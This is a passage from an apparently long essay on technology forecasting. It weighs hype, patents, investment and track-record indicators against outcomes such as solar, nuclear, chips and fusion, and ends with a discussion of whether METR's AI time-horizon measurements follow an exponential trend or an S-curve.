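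These results are hard to reconcile, but they depend heavily on who decides where each technology stands. If Gartner's analysts expect technologies to follow the curve and move them along it every year, the charts will show them following the curve. The charts also can't show the failure of a technology that Gartner has dropped from them. *The Economist*'s figure of about a 40% chance of recovery for a technology in the trough is probably a better starting point than Gartner's curve, which makes recovery look like the normal next stage.

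Being at the peak of Gartner's hype cycle is no more informative. In August 2016, Gartner put machine learning at the peak, with blockchain close behind (Bushell-Embling, 2016, *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*). The shipping company Maersk and the Australian stock exchange gave up on large blockchain projects in 2022. Machine learning went on to produce generative AI, which Gartner considered "over the peak" in 2024, according to EngineerIT's *Gartner 2024 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies highlights developer productivity*.

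### Counting patents

Patents seem to be firmer evidence than news coverage, because an inventor has to describe something new and pay to protect it. The European Patent Office's *EPO study* (2023) found that 3D printing filings grew 26.3% a year between 2013 and 2020, compared with 3.3% for all fields. It counted only inventions with applications in at least two countries. At those rates, yearly 3D printing filings grew about fivefold over the period, while all filings rose by a quarter.

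*A method for the detection and characterization of technology fronts* (Garechana, Río-Belver and colleagues, 2019) counted patents differently and found an even sharper rise. Filings more than quadrupled in 2013, and growth averaged 75% a year from then until 2016. MakerBot was laying off staff during those years, so the patent counts didn't show that households weren't buying printers. They did reflect interest from industrial companies. The largest applicants were General Electric, Raytheon and HP, and the European Patent Office cites estimates that the 3D printing industry's revenue tripled between 2016 and 2022.

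The surge also came too late to predict how fast the machines would improve. The improvement rate for industrial stereolithography is based on only five data points from 1991 to 2006, listed in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). Garechana and colleagues cite other researchers' explanations for the surge, including the expiry of older patents and high expectations for customized products. If high expectations lead companies to file patents, a patent count partly measures hype.

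Christopher Benson, one of the researchers who measured stereolithography's progress, told MIT News that 3D printing had 300 to 500 patents but was improving as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000. He found "almost zero correlation" between the number of patents in a field and its improvement rate.

### Patent networks

Citations between patents are more useful for predicting progress than the number of patents. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) tested several patent measures on 30 technologies with known improvement rates. The best predictor was centrality, which measures how often a patent lies on a path of citations between other patents. Roughly speaking, a patent that builds on 10 earlier patents, directly or indirectly, and leads to 20 later ones connects 200 pairs, while a patent that nobody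 cites connects none.

Raw centrality favors older patents and fields where inventors cite each other heavily. To correct for this, the researchers built 1,000 randomized versions of the US citation network by swapping citations. If patent A cites B and patent C cites D, a swap can make A cite D and C cite B. A and C must be from the same year, as must B and D, and the share of citations within each field must stay the same. The researchers compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the randomized networks, then ranked it against other patents from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1.

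Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, convert a field's average score, X, into an estimated improvement rate with this formula:

k = e^(6.22X − 4.97) · e^(σ²/2)

Here, k is the rate in e^(kt), as in the 3D printing studies. The second factor corrects for converting the estimate back from logarithms. Without it, the estimated rate would be 15% a year for a field with an average score of 0.5 and 29% for a field with 0.6.

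Triulzi and Magee think central fields may improve faster because they borrow more from advances elsewhere. But fast improvement could also make a field central, since inventors in many fields will use and cite a technology that is improving quickly.

Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate, which means centrality accounts for 64% of the variance. Triulzi and colleagues tested the equation that predicts rates from centrality by fitting it to a random half of the 30 technologies, predicting the rates of the other half, and repeating this with different halves. The rates below come from Triulzi and Magee, who used a closely related formula. The last two columns show how much each technology would improve in ten years at those rates.

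| Technology | Measured rate | Rate estimated from patents | Ten-year gain, measured | Ten-year gain, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar cells | 9.5% | 16.1% | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 12.4% | 19 times | 3.5 times |
| Processor chips | 36.3% | 43.6% | 38 times | 78 times |
| Industrial stereolithography | 37.6% | 51.6% | 43 times | 174 times |
| Electronic computation | 33.0% | 102% | 27 times | 27,000 times |

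The estimated rate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fast field from a slow one, but not to forecast a price, because errors in the rate compound over time. The final equation was fitted to these 30 technologies, so its errors on others are likely to be larger.

Singh and colleagues applied the method to nearly the whole US patent system. They sorted about 5 million patents issued between 1976 and 2015 using two classification systems, and counted each overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other as a technology if it contained at least 100 patents. This gave them 1,757 technologies, with an average improvement rate of 19% a year. More than 60% improved by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201, or about one in nine, improved faster than chips, so anyone who claims a new technology will improve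 as fast as chips is predicting something unusual.

The slowest technology was mechanical hair removal and skin treatment, at 1.9% a year, and the 20 fastest all involved software. Network management was the fastest at 228.8%, which would mean improving almost tenfold every year. That figure is hard to believe because the fastest measured rate among the 30 technologies behind the formula was 65%, for optical communication, so the formula extrapolates far beyond its data. It also overestimated the rate for electronic computation, the closest of the 30 to software, by a factor of three.

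Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. This is weaker evidence than Benson's comparison, which used rates from performance data, because Singh and colleagues estimated the rates from patents with a method designed to remove some effects of a field's size.

The method is least useful for the technologies that forecasters argue about most. Singh and colleagues left out around 10,000 small overlaps with fewer than 100 patents, and acknowledge that some may contain important emerging technologies. The formula also assumes that every field improves exponentially, so it can't identify a stall or a technology that doesn't work. For example, scanning probes have enough patents (568) to be included, so the formula can estimate how quickly the instruments are improving, but it can't predict whether anyone will use them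 to build Drexler's factory.

### Investment and Funk's test

In his essay *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019), Funk argued that venture capital and stock prices are poor indicators of innovation. US venture investment had grown about sixfold since 2001, mostly in internet services, while productivity growth remained slow. Investors might still be more careful than journalists because they risk their own money.

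His figures also show that investment can fall while a technology keeps improving. Venture funding for semiconductors dropped sharply between 2002–03 and 2016–17, but chipmakers kept doubling transistor counts. Investment in clean energy boomed only from 2008 to 2012, and solar modules continued to get cheaper afterward. Investors had lost interest in young companies in both industries, but established manufacturers could pay for their own research and factories.

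Funk considered heavy losses at start-ups a better sign of hype. Ride-sharing companies lost more than $7 billion in 2018, and the office-sharing company WeWork also had enormous losses. WeWork went bankrupt in 2023, but Uber made its first annual operating profit that year, so large losses were a poor guide to which company would survive. Funk was more accurate about how ride-sharing might become profitable. The companies used the same cars, drivers and roads as taxis, so he expected profits to require higher fares or lower pay for drivers, and fares did rise considerably.

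Funk also criticized analysts for drawing conclusions about whole industries from one or two companies. The consulting firm McKinsey had used the AI company DeepMind and the thermostat maker Nest, both owned by Google's parent company, to suggest that AI could cut national energy use by 10%. He pointed out that both were losing more than $500 million a year, and that he could find no other evidence of the savings.

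Instead of relying on investment as a guide, Funk suggested asking how existing customers and suppliers are doing, and what advantage the technology has over the one it would replace. He would also ask whether its cost or performance is improving, how similar technologies turned out, and where further improvements would come from. These questions are sensible, but his own judgments in the essay have a mixed record.

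Funk's assessment of fusion was one of his successes. He called the technology disappointing because more than $30 billion of US research funding had produced no electricity. The National Ignition Facility has since passed breakeven, but as of 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity.

Funk's judgment of nanotechnology has held up less clearly. He measured its progress by graphene and carbon nanotubes, whose combined market was far below $5 billion and barely growing. Neither has come close to justifying the trillion-dollar forecast. But the Pfizer and Moderna Covid vaccines carried their genetic material in fat particles about 100 nanometers wide, and sales of the two vaccines exceeded $50 billion in 2021. Counting all of those sales as nanotechnology would repeat the mistake of counting a car's full value because its paint uses nanotechnology. Still, Funk looked only at the most hyped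 materials and missed a very important use of nanotechnology.

He was wrong about electric vehicles. He objected that Tesla had lost money for years, that electric cars had a small market share, and that the average Model 3 cost three times as much as the cheapest conventional car. Tesla has made a profit every year since 2020. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 2.5% of new car sales worldwide in 2019 to more than 20% in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency.

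Funk could have reached the right answer by following his own questions. He noted that battery costs were falling rapidly and named batteries as a possible exception to his general pessimism. BloombergNEF, a research firm that surveys battery prices, had reported that prices fell 85% between 2010 and 2018, or about 21% a year. But Funk gave more weight to Tesla's losses and market share, which reflected the company's position in 2018 but not how quickly electric cars were becoming competitive.

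His record on AI is similarly mixed. He was right that IBM had promised too much for Watson in health care, and IBM agreed to sell most of that business in 2022. But he treated all of AI as overhyped. In 2020 DeepMind, one of his examples of a money-losing start-up, achieved the jump in protein-folding accuracy that chemists had wanted for decades. By late 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Funk was right that two companies were poor evidence for the energy savings McKinsey described, but he could not reliably infer from their losses what AI would be able to do.

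### Attention as evidence

Heavy attention is evidence for a lasting trend only if technologies that keep improving attract more of it than those that don't. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new technologies will improve for decades, and that 80% of those get heavy attention, compared with 60% of the rest. Then 64 technologies get heavy attention, and 16 of them will improve for decades. Knowing that a technology gets heavy attention would therefore raise the estimated probability that it will improve for decades only from 20% to 25%.

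Nobody knows how often attention predicts progress, because most studies begin with technologies that were already famous. Funk's check of *Technology Review*'s picks, for example, had no comparison group of technologies that the magazine ignored. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* looks back at 25 years of the magazine's lists and finds both world-changing technologies and failures, as one would expect if attention were only a weak guide. Newspapers in the 1950s covered both solar cells and nuclear power enthusiastically.

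On this evidence, heavy attention is not a good reason to expect either lasting improvement or a stall. It can affect progress indirectly by attracting money, as when governments subsidized solar power and manufacturers built larger factories. In that case, a forecaster can learn more from what the money buys than from how much people talk about the technology.

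## Which indicators separated lasting progress from stalls

Attention is a weak guide to progress, so a forecaster has to look at the technology itself. The table lists what a forecaster could have found out about each case while the outcome was still open. Chips appear twice because transistor counts and clock speeds had different outcomes. DNA sequencing appears twice because its trend sped up at one point and slowed at another.

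| Technology and date | Measured record | Small, quickly repeated units | Inputs able to keep growing | Further method ready | Paying users | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar modules, 1980 | 24 years | Yes | Yes | Yes, many small ones | Yes | Kept getting cheaper |
| US nuclear plants, 1967 | About 10 years | No | Yes | Yes, larger reactors | Yes | Costs rose |
| Transistors per chip, 1975 | 16 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept growing, more slowly |
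| Chip clock speeds, 2000 | 19 years | Yes | No | No | Yes | Stalled |
| Fusion in tokamaks, 1995 | 26 years | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
| DNA sequencing, 2007 | 6 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cost fell much faster |
| DNA sequencing, 2011 | 10 years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Cost decline slowed sharply |
| 3D printers, 2014 | 15 years (industrial) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Industry yes, households few | Kept improving, but few homes bought one |
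| Molecular nanotechnology, 1992 | None | None built | No | No | No | No measured improvement |

Improvement lasted in four of these rows: solar modules, transistor counts, sequencing in 2007 and 3D printers. Treating a "yes" as a forecast that improvement will last gives each indicator a score out of nine. Several entries are debatable. For example, nuclear power gets a "yes" for inputs because American utilities were ordering many reactors in 1967.

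### The measured record

A forecaster who trusted every technology with a measured record would have been right five times out of nine. They would have avoided molecular nanotechnology but wrongly trusted nuclear power, clock speeds, fusion and, in 2011, sequencing. It is still worth requiring a record, because without one there is no rate to project.

The length of the record didn't separate lasting progress from stalls. Fusion had the longest record in the table, while Moore's 1965 forecast succeeded with five data points. More years of data give a better estimate of the past rate, but this helps only as long as that rate continues. A long record can also show that there is no trend to extend. Farmer and Lafond, for example, could not distinguish 150 years of coal prices from a random walk with no drift. Preferring smooth records would be a mistake when looking for fast progress, because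 the fastest-improving technologies in their hindcasts were also the most volatile.

A recent slowdown is a more useful warning, but it preceded only one of the four disappointments that had a track record. Fusion's progress had slowed sharply by 1995, but early reactors were still getting cheaper in 1967, clock speeds were still rising in 2000, and sequencing costs were still falling steeply in 2011.

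### Small units and repetition

Mass production gives engineers more chances to test ideas. This indicator is right in seven rows, counting molecular nanotechnology as a "no". It is wrong for clock speeds and for sequencing in 2011. Chipmakers could run many experiments, but none stopped transistors from leaking current at low voltages.

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) found that unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in energy technologies' learning rates (how much cost falls with each doubling of cumulative capacity). Unit cost accounted for 22% of the variation in how long technologies took to go from 1% to 50% of their market. Most of the variation therefore has other causes. Cars are cheap compared with power plants but spread slowly, because they needed roads and changed how people organized their lives. The sample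 also includes nuclear power, so the sample isn't a fully independent check on the table.

Size is also hard to separate from complexity. Among energy technologies that consumers and businesses use directly, unit cost accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of parts. McNerney's model of design complexity implies that products improve more slowly when changing one part affects many others. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested this on real technologies and found that these interactions slow improvement. In the models they tested, the improvement rate is inversely proportional to the amount of interaction, so a technology with twice as much interaction would improve half as fast.

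IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains why Malhotra and Schmidt expect complex technologies to learn slowly. Engineers can't easily simulate or test them in a laboratory, so they have to wait for data from full-size plants. If a technology also needs customizing, much of what they learn at one site may be useless at the next. But two forecasters could rate the same technology differently, and in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt called for a more systematic and replicable way to rate complexity and customization.

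### Limits and replacements

A trend often depends on an input that has to keep changing, such as the amount of research or the size of the machines. Asking whether those inputs could keep changing gives the right answer in seven rows, including clock speeds and fusion. Chip voltages were approaching their lower limit, and the next tokamak cost more than any single government would pay. The question gives the wrong answer for nuclear power and for sequencing in 2011, when no input was running out but laboratories had already made their one-time switch to new machines.

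Rising inputs alone are a poor warning, as the decades of growing research effort on chips showed. A forecaster needs to know how much room is left:

years left = ln(limit ÷ current level) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

An input at 1% of its limit reaches that limit in 68 years if it grows 7% a year, but in less than seven if it doubles every year. The limit is usually hard to estimate, but errors matter less when growth is fast. If the true limit were ten times higher, the slow-growing input would take another 34 years to reach it, and the fast-growing one only about three.

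Asking whether a further method is ready gives the right answer in seven of the eight rows with a clear entry, the best score in the table. It gives the wrong answer for nuclear power, where larger reactors were available and utilities bought them, but they turned out to be more expensive. A replacement should therefore count as ready only if someone has built it, used it outside the laboratory and measured an advantage over the old method. Second-generation sequencing machines met that standard in 2007, but large reactors did not in 1967, because utilities had ordered many of them before finishing any. The indicator would have no failures under this stricter rule, but that is weak evidence that it works, because the rule was added to correct the nuclear case.

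### Improvement and adoption

Paying users are a weaker sign of continued improvement; this indicator was right in six rows of the table. Utilities, computer buyers and genetics laboratories kept spending after their technologies disappointed. Customers help pay for the next round of research and factories, as they did for solar modules, but their spending can't remove a physical limit.

It matters who adopts a technology. Home 3D printers had buyers in 2014, but few of them were the ordinary households that the largest sales forecasts required. Falling prices and better machines didn't show that households had anything they wanted to print. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) gave the example of automated grocery stores, which were forecast in the 1960s and had become technically feasible, but which people didn't want.

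A forecaster should therefore judge improvement by the measured record, the inputs and the next method, and judge adoption by existing customers. Small units are relevant to both, though in Wilson's data they were more closely related to falling costs than to fast adoption. The evidence for the adoption indicator is particularly thin, because 3D printing is the only technology in the table that improved without gaining its predicted market.

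*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting technological changes, which is a broader reason to keep the two apart.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

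In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurd failure). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

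Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were accurate in computers and communication, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

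Albright's explanation is that computers and communication already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. This supports using a measured record, but the explanation was made after the fact and depends on one field out of nine. The cost of American reactors had also been falling until about 1967, so someone looking for sustained trends that year could have chosen nuclear power as well as computers. Materials, transport and drugs had also been making real progress, but Kay points out that projecting their historical pace in 1966 would have led people to expect far more than happened.

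The forecasts about computers may also have been easier. Many businesses already used computers in 1967, while nobody had put a person into hibernation for months. Muehlhauser notes that there is no record of how likely other experts thought each innovation was at the time, so nobody can measure how difficult the forecasts were.

Grading affects the score less than one might expect. Andy Hines, a professional futurist, judged that 49% of the forecasts on the same list had clearly happened and another 25% had come close. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and counted 12 (38%) as successes.

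Those 32 were part of a study of 435 forecasts from 16 documents, each forecast looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, usually within 30% of the forecast's length. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. Mullins estimated that a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. An earlier study by the same firm, Fye and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), also found that quantitative methods did better.

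This is evidence for using a measured record, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 document. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so the choice of document mattered about as much as the choice of method. Many of the forecasts were about population or the economy rather than technology. Mullins tried to predict accuracy from combinations of method, subject, time frame and place of origin, and found no model that worked well enough.

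### Luu's review of futurists

The programmer Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found predictions old enough to check, and scored them strictly as written. Many were too vague or too far in the future to score. Among the futurists with enough scorable predictions, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% (4 out of 59) and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

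Luu then added people he remembered as having good records. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9, and the economist Bryan Caplan, by his own count, had won all 23 of his bets. Luu concluded that accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, while the futurists relied on a few big ideas, often exponential growth.

This need not contradict Albright, who credits trends with the best forecasts, because many of the errors Luu describes came from forecasters skipping questions about the other indicators.

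Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year within a decade. Luu puts the actual US gain at 0.2 years per year, with no sign of acceleration. To reach one year per year in a decade, the gain would have to grow by 17% a year from Luu's figure, compared with 7% from Kurzweil's. A plot of past life expectancy would have shown that it wasn't growing exponentially.

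In 1970, Alvin Toffler cited top travel speeds of 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon afterward. He expected such rapid change to continue, but nobody has since traveled much faster than the Apollo astronauts. Kaku recognized that chipmaking methods would reach their limits, but assumed that optical, molecular or DNA computers would eventually take over, though none was close to meeting the standard for readiness. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

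Luu also recalls that around 2000, undergraduate courses taught that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in computer performance. If so, a forecaster could have predicted at the time that clock speeds would not keep rising, though this would have taken some confidence because the chip industry still projected much faster clocks in its own roadmap.

Luu's comparison of good and bad forecasters is less reliable than his individual examples. He acknowledges that he chose the good ones because he already knew they were good. Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, and Caplan mostly bet against unlikely claims, which is easier than predicting a large change. Wise found that expertise in a particular field was unrelated to accuracy, which casts doubt on Luu's main conclusion. There is also no agreed standard for a good score. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog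 Cold Takes, judged similar forecasts by science fiction writers less harshly and noted that the choice of benchmark is subjective.

Together, Albright and Luu support looking for a measured trend and then checking what could end it. Neither tested whether small units matter, and neither rated technologies on a list of indicators before knowing the outcomes.

### How the list could mislead

The table has the same weakness. Anyone who fills it in knows that fusion stalled, which makes it easy to write "no" under "further method ready". In 1995 ITER's designers might have written "yes". The outcomes also depend on how one defines a stall. Transistor counts doubled about every year before 1975 and about every two years afterward, which a strict definition could count as a stall.

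The table has only nine rows, covering seven technologies. An indicator no better than a coin flip would still sort at least seven of the nine correctly about 9% of the time. Someone who tried 20 such independent indicators would have an 85% chance of finding at least one that scored that well. People have proposed far more than 20 explanations for why technologies succeed, and those in the table are there partly because they fit famous cases.

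The indicators also overlap. Small products tend to be cheap, which makes it easier to find paying customers, whose purchases pay for more research. A technology with four "yes" entries may have only one or two separate advantages, so adding up the entries would exaggerate the evidence. There is also no good basis for giving the indicators numerical weights.

### Testing the list in advance

Nobody has tested this list on forecasts made before the outcomes were known. In a fair test, researchers would first choose technologies by a rule, such as taking everything on a magazine's annual list plus a random sample from patent records. Otherwise, they would tend to choose technologies they already had opinions about. At least two people would independently rate each technology on every indicator, and the researchers would publish the ratings and how often the raters agreed.

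Each forecast would need a measure, a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that the cost of storing a kilowatt-hour in a certain type of battery will fall at least 8% a year for the next ten years. Luu's review shows why precise wording matters. An admirer credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing the same list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%.

Researchers could grade the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of their list. If that meant a 90% chance for each innovation, their average score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

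To be useful, the list's ratings would also have to predict progress better than a simpler method. For technologies with a cost record, that method could be Farmer and Lafond's forecast, which uses only past costs. For technologies without a record, the comparison would be the share of similar technologies that had ever started to improve.

Suppose trends last for 80% of the technologies that have an indicator and 50% of those that don't. Researchers would need about 40 technologies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Mullins could verify only 57% of the usable forecasts, so starting with about 140 technologies in total would be safer. The results would take ten years.

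A historical version would be quicker. Raters would see only documents from before a cutoff date, with the names of the technologies removed, and researchers would compare the raters' forecasts with what happened next. Raters would probably still recognize fusion or solar power, so lesser-known products from the cost databases would work better. Few people remember how the price of a particular industrial chemical changed in the 1960s.

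## Measuring AI capability: exponential growth or an S-curve

AI capability has no natural unit comparable to the price per watt of solar modules. Researchers usually report the percentage of a test's questions that an AI model answers correctly. These scores can't exceed 100%, so they level off however quickly the models improve. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no built-in maximum, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

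The time horizons METR measures for leading models have risen roughly exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the same data fit an S-curve that was already past its inflection point. Later models scored well above that curve, but by then METR's tests had become too easy to measure the best models precisely.

### From timed tasks to a trend

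METR first times how long people take to complete each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. In one of the longer tasks, described by Understanding AI, programmers take about eight hours to speed up trading software by writing custom code for graphics chips.

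Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. This logistic curve describes how one model's chance of success varies with task length, and using it does not imply that progress over time follows an S-curve.

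METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is h · (1/4)^(1/β). For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The last step is a regression of the logarithm of the time horizon on the model's release date, d:

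ln h = a + b · d

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. METR's exponential trend accounted for 98% of the variation in its original data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
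| January 2026 revision, whole period | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |

The forecast depends heavily on the period used to estimate the doubling time. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about 30 hours after two years, while one of 131 days gives about 109 hours. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* looked only at the newest models in the revision and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but warned that this could be due to METR's choice of tasks.

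The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long a person would take, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew the software would often be faster. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

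### An S-curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, plotted against release date, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, several months before the newest models in the data were released. METR had said that any inflection point would be far in the future.

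The two fits differ so much partly because they use different measures of error. METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137, so a curve that is 20% off for both has errors of 0.8 minutes and 27 minutes. Squaring makes the GPT-5 error count more than a thousand times as much, whereas the two errors count equally on a logarithmic scale.

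Early models therefore have almost no influence on the S-curve. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds. A curve that put it at two minutes would be 60 times too high, but this would add less to the total squared error than missing GPT-5's time horizon by 2%. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the last year or so of models, when the rise looked fairly straight on an ordinary chart.

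Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which is a few minutes for GPT-4 but hours for recent models. An S-curve is also hard to fit to the whole record, because the percentage growth of a logistic curve can only fall, while the growth of time horizons has sped up since 2023.

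Ge and colleagues had a second model that allows for this speedup. It splits a model's capability into base ability, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and reasoning, which comes from further training to work through a problem in steps. OpenAI released the first major reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The formula multiplies the two:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

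Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Models without reasoning have only the base part. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

They also proved, more generally, that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first. Its percentage growth then falls as the components level off one by one, and the product flattens after the last. As with the chain of S-curves in chipmaking, continued growth depends on another breakthrough. Ge and colleagues left it to people who know the technology to judge whether one was coming.

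Ge and colleagues based their case for levelling off mostly on how well the curves fit the data. Their single S-curve had about a twelfth of the squared error of METR's exponential. They acknowledged that this comparison was unfair, because the S-curve was designed to minimize that error and METR's line wasn't. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They presented levelling off as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

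### Past the implied ceiling

Even so, the single S-curve implies a ceiling that researchers can test against later measurements. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025, so the ceiling is twice that month's time horizon.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures for models released around that date. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. If the curve ran between them, its ceiling was somewhere between 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

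AI models had already passed that ceiling when the paper came out on 9 February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. METR had published that result in December, but Ge and colleagues didn't include it. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and in May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

Some of these figures come from METR's revised set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower bound is well above the implied ceiling.

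The two-part model is harder to check because its forecast doesn't diverge from METR's until July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every seven months gives just under 7 hours by then, so both forecasts were probably around that level. Opus 4.6 had already passed it in February. Reasoning could at most double after its inflection point in June, so if base ability had nearly levelled off, the two-part model's ceiling was around 13 hours.

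METR's update of November 2026 suggests that models have passed this as well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two-part model could be right that progress comes in waves and still have badly underestimated the current one.

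### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

METR's objection to fitting a logistic curve is that growth hasn't slowed yet, and tiny differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. Suppose the best model's time horizon is 10 minutes in year 0 and 20 minutes in year 1. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so a third measurement would determine the ceiling.

| Horizon measured in year 2 | Implied ceiling | Forecast for year 5 |
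| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 minutes | 50 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 36 minutes | 100 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 38 minutes | 200 minutes | 138 minutes |
| 39 minutes | 400 minutes | 193 minutes |
| 40 minutes | None | 320 minutes |

Raising the last measurement by 11%, from 36 to 40 minutes, removes the ceiling of 100 minutes. Above 40 minutes, the growth rate would be rising and no logistic curve would fit. Real time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two. Having 15 models instead of three averages out some of the error but doesn't help much if all 15 come from the part of the curve that looks exponential.

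The same table shows that METR's straight line doesn't prove there is no ceiling nearby. The data in the second row are within 10% of a perfect exponential, yet the ceiling is less than three times the latest measurement. A trend with a doubling time of 131 days would grow by that much in about six months. METR is right that early data give no good reason to believe in a particular ceiling, but such data can't rule one out either.

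### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Any bend in the trend should show up first in the newest models, where measurements are now least reliable. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January 2026 revision brought the total to 228 tasks, in 79 groups of similar tasks, but none takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

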